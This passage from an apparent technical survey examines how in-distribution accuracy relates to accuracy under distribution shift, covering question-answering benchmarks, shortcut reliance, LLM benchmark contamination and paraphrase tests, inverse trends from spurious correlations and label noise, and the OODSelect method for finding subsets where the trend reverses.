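| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 |

The pretrained transformers mostly have smaller gaps between ID and OOD accuracy. The study doesn't fit a baseline, so it doesn't control for ID accuracy as effective robustness (ρ) does. Some models can still be compared at similar ID accuracy. BERT Base and the LSTM with GloVe vectors, for example, are only half a point apart on IMDb, but BERT Base is 7.7 points better on SST-2. ID accuracy therefore does not determine OOD accuracy on this shift, and pretraining appears to help even when ID accuracy is similar.

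The evidence that RoBERTa's more diverse pretraining data improved its robustness is weaker. If the baseline has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through BERT Large, it predicts that RoBERTa will score 90.8% when SST-2 is the shifted set and 91.8% when IMDb is. RoBERTa scored 91.0% and 92.8%, so higher ID accuracy could account for most of its advantage over BERT Large. The slope is an assumption, but the gaps alone can't rule this out. RoBERTa's pretraining data are also larger, not only more varied. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that quantity can't be the whole explanation for the robustness of pretrained transformers, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the GloVe vectors from about 840 billion.

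Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, another pretrained transformer, did not have smaller gaps, whereas larger image networks usually do.

The reading task, ReCoRD, shows how misleading gaps can be. Its questions concern articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the score is the percentage of answers that match exactly:

| Model | Trained on CNN: CNN | Daily Mail | Trained on Daily Mail: Daily Mail | CNN |
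|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
| BERT Large | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

BERT Large loses 7.4 points when it is trained on CNN and then tested on the Daily Mail, but gains 4.3 in the other direction, which suggests that the Daily Mail questions are harder. A better comparison keeps the test fixed and changes the training source. On the CNN questions, BERT Large scores 67.2 after training on CNN and 65.5 after training on the Daily Mail, so the shift itself lowers its score by 1.7 points. None of the five models in the full results loses more than about 2 points from the shift on either test. Most of the gap on this task therefore comes from the difference in question difficulty.

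### A line for question answering

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, avoided much of this problem by changing only the source of the text. They followed the procedure used to build SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages whose answers are all stretches of those passages, to collect new questions about four kinds of text. They then tested more than 100 models that other groups had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

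| New test set | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The scores fall close to a line on all four sets, and the probit scale improves the fit on Amazon reviews from 0.89 to 0.94. As with images, the original score predicts a model's rank well, while the size of the loss depends on the new source. The researchers could not trace the losses to differences in answer type, sentence structure or required reasoning.

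The researchers produced the human scores themselves, answering about 1,000 questions per set after practising on 500. They averaged 95.1 on SQuAD, the same as XLNet, the best model, but on Amazon reviews they scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. The questions therefore allow higher scores than the line predicts, and the line describes only the models of the time.

Some models also deviated from the line. XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times test set, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores. Delphi, trained on six question-answering datasets, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon. Many other models with the same kind of extra training scored near the line, so training on several datasets doesn't reliably add robustness.

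### Fine-tuning and prompting

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the survey to over 350 models and 15 shifted datasets. The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers used SQuAD as the ID test and drew the baseline through fully fine-tuned models, then compared different ways of adapting a pretrained model to the task:

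| Method | What changes | Position relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, plus a new layer that selects the answer in the passage | On it |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | The same, with only a few training examples | Close to it |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small share of the weights, or a few added ones | Little different from full fine-tuning |
| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | The existing weights, trained on a few examples to write out the answer | Above it |
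| In-context learning | No weights; the prompt contains solved examples | Well above it |
| Zero-shot use | No weights; the prompt contains no examples | Well above it |

Fine-tuned models with different architectures followed the same line, and two training methods designed for robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not raise models above it. For the large GPT models above the line, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 raised the SQuAD score but lowered ρ, much as fine-tuning does with CLIP.

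In-context learning had a high ρ but was not the better choice. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with in-context learning, and the two did about equally well under shift. SQuAD is also not truly in-distribution for a model that never trained on it, so a second ID test might reduce the apparent robustness, as it did for CLIP models.

Model size had little effect on ρ in fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, but with few-shot prompt fine-tuning, two GPT models with more than a billion parameters had a higher ρ than the other models. None of the others was that large, so Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture caused the difference.

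These results are averages over 15 shifts, and two datasets depart from the pattern. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from web searches, a better SQuAD score brought less improvement than usual. Among zero-shot and in-context models, only the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B had an advantage there. On DROP, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and quickly after that, much like the bend in the ImageNet-A results.

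### Equal accuracy, different shortcuts

Training the same model many times tests more closely the claim that in-distribution accuracy determines robustness. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

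All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI test. The researchers then tested them on HANS, which exposes reliance on three shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

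ID accuracy barely predicts which copies will handle these pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. But accuracy was reasonably consistent across copies on five of HANS's six main categories.

Mania and Sra's explanation of why accuracies fall on a line requires that models make similar mistakes and that the distribution shift be limited. The copies met the first condition on MNLI, where any two of them gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average. But HANS probably breaks the second condition, because it contains many sentence pairs of a kind on which the copies disagree.

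Different pretraining runs add further variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared models on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of answers, while pairs from different runs agreed on 81.9%.

OOD results don't always vary much with the random seed. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with different seeds and found no substantial difference in average robustness across the question-answering sets. A shortcut may fail on too few ordinary questions from another source to reveal differences between the models.

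Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*. They measured how much popular question-answering models trained only on SQuAD, and some models they trained themselves, relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated how much less accurate each model was on the second group.

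They then ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and by accuracy on each dataset, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones:

| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

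Three OOD sets are slightly better guides to shortcut reliance than the ID test, and two are much worse. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely 23% more on shortcuts than the least reliant model. The comparison may favour SQuAD a little, since the shortcut measure uses SQuAD's own questions. OOD accuracy can mislead partly because the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore do well on a "shifted" test by using a shortcut that worked in training, in which case high OOD accuracy is poor evidence of robustness.

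### When nobody knows what is in-distribution

The examples used for each model's task training in these studies are known. Today's large language models learn from vast collections of text that their developers often don't disclose and that may contain the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched public training collections for benchmark questions and found that text in one collection contaminates 27.7% of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge, which tests science questions. Estimates depend on the method and the sample. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) put the rate at 13.8% for 513 MMLU questions.

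A public benchmark is neither a clean ID test nor a clean OOD test, because models may have seen it in training. Comparing models that could have seen it with models that couldn't doesn't solve the problem, since newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy when answering directly (94.9%) and a contamination score of about 90%. The older GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 85.7% and a contamination score of about 30%.

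To check whether models have memorised the wording of test questions, researchers rewrite the questions and test many models on both versions. If memorised wording inflates a model's original score, the model should fall below the line relating the two scores for the other models. On SQuAD, for example, only three models departed from the line relating development and test scores, and all three had trained on the public development questions.

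Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words in MMLU with synonyms and then tested 23 models on the result. They lost 7.7 points on average. Changes to sentence structure alone cost 1.6. The published scores follow a line closely, even in plain percentages. A least-squares fit gives

score_reworded ≈ 0.86 · score_original + 1.8

with an R² of 0.996, or 0.99 without the three weakest models. Every model lies within about 2 points of the line. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-Nano fall furthest below it, by 2.2 and 2.1 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is furthest above, by 1.4. With nearly 16,000 questions, differences of 2 points are probably real, but they are small beside the range of original scores, from 13% to 86%.

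The five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, change by +0.3, −2.7, −5.7, −8.7 and −9.5 points in order of increasing size. All five lie within about a point of the fitted line, and the larger models appear more fragile because the weakest have little accuracy to lose. On AMEGA, a test of clinical knowledge with free-form answers, however, the smallest Gemma lost the most. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task, and they found that rankings were less stable on complex tasks.

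The average drop also reflects more than memorisation. In one of their examples, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which replaces a technical term that a student would need to recognise. The same caution applies to the 7.0-point loss that *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports for six models on 100 MMLU questions with more indirect wording.

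Other comparisons also find that rewording the questions mostly preserves the ranking of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks, paraphrasing the questions but not the answer options. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrased questions and one did better, yet τ between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently across paraphrases. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent. Several of the smaller models had identical scores near chance on nearly every benchmark, which suggests that they chose the same option every time. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics problems, found similar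 scores on original and rephrased problems. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 4 points, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the 12 models tested.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, added newly generated questions, which no model could have memorised. They analysed the answers of 47 public models on ARC, MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence). The original ranking correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on paraphrases and at 0.972 with the ranking on new questions. The lowest correlation on any one benchmark was 0.862, for the new HellaSwag questions. These rank correlations show that the order of the models holds, but not how close the relationship between their scores is to linear.

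Models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions served as a check that the method could detect memorisation. On GSM8K, two of these models fell 10 and 17 places in the ranking when paraphrases replaced the original questions. No public model's overall rank changed by more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both paraphrases and new questions: Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B on MMLU. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat had the largest advantage, at 16 points over paraphrases and 6 over new questions, relative to the typical model.

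Contamination that helps all models equally would move the whole line and leave the ranking unchanged, so this method can't detect it. The models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are also several generations old. Xiao and Cheng warn that a developer could evade the test by training on paraphrases and newly generated variants, and that reinforcement learning in newer reasoning models can stop the test from detecting memorisation.

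## Datasets where higher accuracy predicts little, or predicts worse results

Under most of the shifts discussed so far, OOD accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy. On some datasets, however, models with the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy, and on others the trend bends or falls. A falling trend matters most to a developer, because the model with the highest ID accuracy is then a poor choice for the shifted data.

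### Scattered accuracies on tissue slides

Camelyon17 contains small images of tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. A classifier has to decide whether each image contains tumour tissue, and the OOD test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The shift comes largely from differences in how hospitals stain and scan their slides.

Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and simpler models on this task with different random seeds. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so luck in single runs can't explain all of it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make ID accuracy a better predictor. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

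On such a dataset, a network's high effective robustness (ρ) would be weak evidence that its training method improves robustness. Any baseline predicts the same OOD accuracy for all models with 95% ID accuracy, so their values of ρ would differ by up to 45 points.

One possible cause is that pictures from the same slide or hospital look alike. A test set full of near-copies behaves like a much smaller one, because a model that fails on one picture tends to fail on similar ones. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by making several altered versions of each picture in a small set. This increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more when they did it to the test set than when they did it to the training set. The explanation is therefore plausible for Camelyon17, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

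Correlations were also weaker elsewhere, including on an alternative split of the wildlife images and on CIFAR-10 images with simple noise. A change in covariance may explain the CIFAR-10 result. The same corruptions gave more linear trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and it is unclear why.

### Curved trends between subpopulations

A subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that appear in both the training and test data. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied six such shifts and trained 500 models for each, varying the architecture, training length and other settings. Three of the datasets contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not under the shift. In one, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The other three datasets have a rare group but no obvious spurious correlation.

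In the main experiments, 90% of the ID data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the OOD data contained equal shares. If M is a model's accuracy on the majority and m its accuracy on the minority, then

acc_ID = 0.9 · M + 0.1 · m

acc_OOD = 0.5 · M + 0.5 · m

Liang and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the minority against their accuracy on the majority and found a curve they call a "moon shape". The curve bent most on the datasets with a spurious correlation, and over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

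Suppose a change in training raises M from 90% to 95% and lowers m from 50% to 40%. ID accuracy then rises from 86% to 89.5%, while OOD accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%. With these proportions, ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions whenever minority accuracy falls by more than majority accuracy rises, but by less than nine times as much.

The curve persisted among models trained for the same number of epochs, and in both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. In a controlled experiment, strengthening a spurious correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced. This is better evidence that spurious correlations cause the curve than the comparison between datasets is.

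ID accuracy may still be informative despite these results. Liang and colleagues stress that its relation to OOD accuracy is precise, so a curved baseline could predict OOD accuracy well, much as the two-piece baseline does for ImageNet-A. They also found that methods based on agreement between models systematically overestimate OOD accuracy when there is a spurious correlation. This is probably because models using the same shortcut agree with each other even when they are wrong.

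### When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises

In a large survey of fine-tuned networks, *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel and colleagues found that out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy on some datasets. On others, plotting one against the other gave a vertical line, a horizontal line or no clear trend. They found no dataset where out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that such falling trends do occur, and that earlier studies missed them because of the models they chose to compare.

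Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer from random weights. They used ten new seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs, for each network, which gave 1,000 models.

They also wanted models that used different features of the pictures. For this they trained 24 last layers at once on each frozen network and minimised

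loss = classification loss + λ · similarity of the gradients

A gradient here describes how a classifier's output changes when each input feature changes slightly. Classifiers with similar gradients react to the same features, so the second term pushes the 24 copies to rely on different ones. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this value gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

With ordinary training, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose for nearly all ten networks, mostly because of longer training. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, and the pattern was sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. The deliberately varied models covered a wider range and made the pattern obvious. Their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as if the classifiers had begun to fit details specific to the training hospitals.

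Unlike models that deviate from the line because they mix in random guesses, some of the varied models had higher OOD accuracy than models with better ID accuracy. This is a real improvement under the shift that does not depend on a baseline.

To show how a study could miss the falling trends, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks in one graph. The trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like those in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues. Differences in overall OOD accuracy between the networks hide the smaller changes within each one.

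Choosing models by ID accuracy causes a similar problem. If researchers keep only the training settings and stopping points with the best ID accuracy, they discard any model with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The methods it tested all reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, and Teney and colleagues point out that this range is too narrow to show a correlation.

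They then tested five other datasets with standard training methods, using ten seeds and recording the accuracies after every pass. They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of the five:

| Dataset | Task | What changes under the shift | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort research abstracts into 172 categories | Time period | Clear trade-off |
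| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart | Which background goes with which bird | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Which groups the comments mention | Trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal when training only the last layer |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Time period | Mostly rising |

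Waterbirds is weaker evidence about natural shifts because the dataset reverses the link between bird and background by design. In addition, the usual OOD score for Waterbirds and CivilComments is accuracy on the worst group, which can fall even if average accuracy rises. The abstracts and the tissue slides are better evidence that an inverse trend can occur in practice.

Andreassen and colleagues had found that pretrained networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning while their OOD accuracy still rises. But on the datasets with a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, OOD accuracy itself falls late in training, so stopping when ID accuracy is highest can mean stopping too late.

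Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse trends are. They also note that the best published methods on Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their own experiments. The trade-off they found is therefore specific to the networks and training methods they tested, and a better method can avoid it.

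### Why a large shift can reverse the trend

Teney and colleagues explain the trade-off with a linear model that uses invariant features, which have the same relation to the answer on ID and OOD data, and spurious features, which become less reliable under the shift. They prove that adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error and, if the feature's reliability changes enough, raises the OOD error.

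A small case shows how much change is needed. Let the correct answer be y = x₁ + e, where x₁ is the invariant feature and e is random noise with a variance of 1. A model that uses only x₁ has an average squared error of 1 on both ID and OOD data. Now add a spurious feature

x₂ = y + α · n

where n is independent noise with a variance of 1, and α is 1 on the ID data. The best prediction on the ID data is then ½x₁ + ½x₂, and its average squared error is

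error = ¼ + ¼ · α²

On the ID data, the error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the shift raises α to 3, the OOD error rises from 1 to 2.5, so the model with the lower ID error is much worse under the shift.

If α rises only to 1.5, the OOD error is about 0.81. The spurious feature is less reliable than before, but using it still gives better predictions than ignoring it, so the model with the lower ID error also has the lower OOD error. This relationship reverses only when α exceeds √3, or about 1.73. A rising trend therefore does not prove that models ignore spurious features, since the shift may be too mild to make those features harmful.

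This fits the informal ordering that Teney and colleagues propose, in which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy under small shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and larger shifts can weaken or reverse the trend. More data from the same source would not solve the problem in this example, because the model already uses the best possible weights for the ID data, and those weights cause the lower accuracy under the shift.

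### Label noise and memorised mistakes

Real training sets contain wrong labels, and large networks can often fit them all. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting wrong labels can reverse the usual trend, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under distribution shift.

Their first experiment used coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether a digit was below five, and the digit's colour partly predicted the answer. The researchers gave some training pictures the wrong label and trained small networks until they made no errors on the training set. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but they had lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

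The second experiment uses satellite pictures with 30 classes, selected so that the region of the world partly predicts the class. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying their architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay. In the noisy version, they corrupted labels with a probability of one half:

| Training labels | Does the network fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
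|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Yes | Rising |
| Half corrupted | Yes | Falling |
| Half corrupted | No, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network | Rising, but weaker than without noise |

The first row also has a spurious correlation, but its trend did not reverse, so the correlation alone was not enough. The third row shows that noisy labels were not enough either, unless the network memorised them. Further tests suggest that the spurious correlation was also necessary on these two datasets.

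If someone labels a picture of a school as a hospital, the features that identify schools can't produce that label, so the network has to memorise it using something else that distinguishes the picture, such as an irrelevant detail. Sanyal and colleagues call features with no bearing on the true label nuisance features. Relying on them may do little harm on ID data but can cause many errors when a shift changes them.

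They prove this for a linear classifier. The signal features determine the correct label, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. The proof requires three conditions:

- The classifier gives every nuisance feature it uses a weight of at least τ and at most M, ignoring the sign.
- On average, the shift moves these features in the direction that works against their weights, with a strength of at least γ.
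- For correctly classified pictures, the weighted total that decides the answer is small enough for the shift to change its sign.

Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, C the largest total, and σ the scale of the random variation in the shift. For an example that the classifier places in the positive class, the probability that the shift reverses the answer is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

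With the invented values τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 1 and σ = 1, this minimum is about 12% for 25 nuisance features, 89% for 50 and more than 99.9% for 100. Many small weights can therefore do great damage together, even if each has little effect alone.

The second condition explains why this result is compatible with the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, which assumes that the shift's direction is independent of the classifier. A spurious correlation can produce a shift against the learned weights even without an adversary, because the classifier learns to rely on the correlation that the shift weakens.

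Simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features agreed with the theory. When 20% of the labels were wrong, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. Without label noise, more data improved both. ID and OOD accuracy were clearly inversely related only when the shift pointed strongly against the weights, and the relationship became more positive as the angle between the shift and the weights approached 90 degrees.

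Sanyal and colleagues thus identify a cause that developers can address by cleaning the labels or stopping training before the network memorises them. Their experiments give less evidence of how often this happens, because the team added both the label noise and the spurious correlation on purpose, and corrupting half the labels is extreme.

### Benchmarks for spurious correlations

Researchers have built several collections of datasets to compare methods meant to make models ignore spurious correlations. On many of these datasets, ordinary training matches or beats the special methods, and higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because most of the datasets do not test for reliance on spurious correlations, rather than because such correlations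 rarely matter in practice.

They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A dataset where out-of-distribution accuracy still rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy therefore fails the conditions. In the regression example above, if α rises from 1 to 1.5, the spurious feature becomes less reliable, but a model that uses it still beats one that doesn't. A benchmark that used this shift to detect reliance on the spurious feature would therefore give the higher score to the model that relies on it.

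Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were suitable for testing reliance on spurious features. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly break correlations that held before.

The argument undermines the use of accuracy on the line as evidence that models have learned the right features, but the benchmarks can still be useful for other purposes. A hospital that wants to know how a classifier will do on next year's patients needs a test that resembles those patients, even if every model that does well on it uses a shortcut. A dataset without a line isn't necessarily a good test of spurious correlations, since label noise or near-duplicates among the test images can also weaken the trend. And if researchers keep only datasets without a rising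 line, their results can't show how common such datasets are.

### Searching for subsets with an inverse trend

A rising trend on a whole test set can hide a falling one on part of it. Kaplun and colleagues had already found a set of CIFAR-10 pictures on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy did worse, in *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets systematically:

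1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again with models that played no part in the search.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the method gives each example a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

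correlation(acc_ID, acc_OOD on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − Σs)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and 20% for the final measurement.

For each dataset, the next table shows the largest subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, which they treat as an inverse trend. Pearson correlation is calculated from the probit-scaled accuracies, while Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

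| OOD data | Examples | Pearson, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
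| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Spearman's correlation is positive on hospital 5 and PACS, so the inverse trend there probably depends on a few unusual models. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not change their findings, which is true for the chest X-rays but not for these two subsets. They acknowledge that a subset as small as the one from PACS may not be informative.

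Camelyon17 has a correlation of 0.99 here for one hospital, although Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend. The two studies used different models. A high Pearson correlation can also come largely from the gap between very weak and good models, even when the good models vary a great deal among themselves. Hospital 5 shows signs of this, as its Spearman correlation on all images is only 0.48.

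Chest X-rays are the strongest medical example. The models learned to detect any abnormality from four X-ray collections, and the OOD images came from a fifth. On all 71,433 OOD images, models with higher ID accuracy did better. On a selected 30,000, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was −0.99, and on 50,000 it was still −0.83. On 55,000 it was −0.46 in the paper's full results but −0.60 in one of its figures.

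The subset of 55,000 X-rays had nearly the same share of normal X-rays as the full set (39% against 38%), so the search had not just selected one class. The label for miscellaneous conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% against 61%). The 61% is surprisingly high, since it would mean that almost every abnormal X-ray in the full set has this label. The subset also differed in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible.

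These differences suggest that the subset is not arbitrary, but they don't identify a shortcut that the better models used. The researchers also had AI models describe the selected pictures, but the results were less convincing. For PACS, where the OOD pictures are sketches, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions". The researchers call this approach inconsistent.

### Would any search find such subsets?

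A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance, but that correlation should vanish on models not used in the search. The reported correlations come from such models, so chance can't explain values like −0.99. On the chest X-rays, the trend weakened but stayed negative when the search and the final test used different architecture families.

A harder objection is that better models may reliably do worse on some examples in any dataset, even without a distribution shift. For example, two models might score 70% and 80% on an ordinary ID test, with both right on 65% of the examples, only the weaker one right on 5%, only the stronger one right on 15%, and both wrong on 15%. Removing the examples that only the stronger model gets right leaves 85% of the test, on which the weaker model scores 82% and the stronger one 76%.

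A large inverse subset is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because the search can include many examples on which all models do about equally well, as long as it leaves out enough of those that favour better models. With thousands of models, the subset still needs some examples on which better models tend to do worse, and the results on new models show that such examples exist. But we can't tell from a subset's size how many of them it contains.

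The correlation doesn't measure the size of the loss either. Suppose all models are right on 95% of the examples in a subset, and accuracy on the other 5% falls from 60% to 40% as ID accuracy rises. Accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 98% to 97%, yet the correlation can be close to −1.

Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with three alternatives. Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full data. Subsets of the examples least similar to the ID data, as measured by CLIP, also often had positive correlations. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples usually had correlations near zero, which the researchers take as evidence that OODSelect does not merely find hard or mislabelled examples.

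The comparison with misclassified examples is only partly convincing. An example that every model gets wrong can't produce any correlation, so the very hardest examples will show correlations near zero. For hospital 5, a larger set of hard examples did give a clear inverse trend, with a Spearman correlation of −0.74 for the 2,500 most misclassified pictures, compared with +0.26 for the 2,500 chosen by OODSelect.

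Mislabelled examples can also produce the pattern that OODSelect selects for. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a good model tends to give the true answer and be marked wrong, while a weak model may match the wrong label by chance. In a two-class task, a model that correctly classifies 90% of such images scores 10% on them, and one that correctly classifies 60% scores 40%. Many of these images would not be among the most misclassified, so the comparison with hard examples can't rule out mislabelling.

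Another result counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the selected subsets without training them on the ID data. The models' ID accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on every subset, and the lowest correlation was 0.62. If most of the decisive examples were mislabeled, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The researchers warn against reading these correlations as evidence of robustness, because the ID images and the subsets may be equally unlike, or equally like, the models' training data.

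Running the same search on held-out ID examples would distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the inverse subsets found there were just as large and steep, they would reflect ordinary differences between models or label errors. If they were much smaller, the distribution shift would be the more likely cause. Checking the labels of the selected X-rays by hand would also help.

Even if spurious correlations explain the inverse subsets, the rising trend on the full data still holds for average accuracy. A hospital could choose the classifier with the best ID accuracy and get better average results across its patients, but worse results for some of them. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy on large inverse subsets alongside the average.
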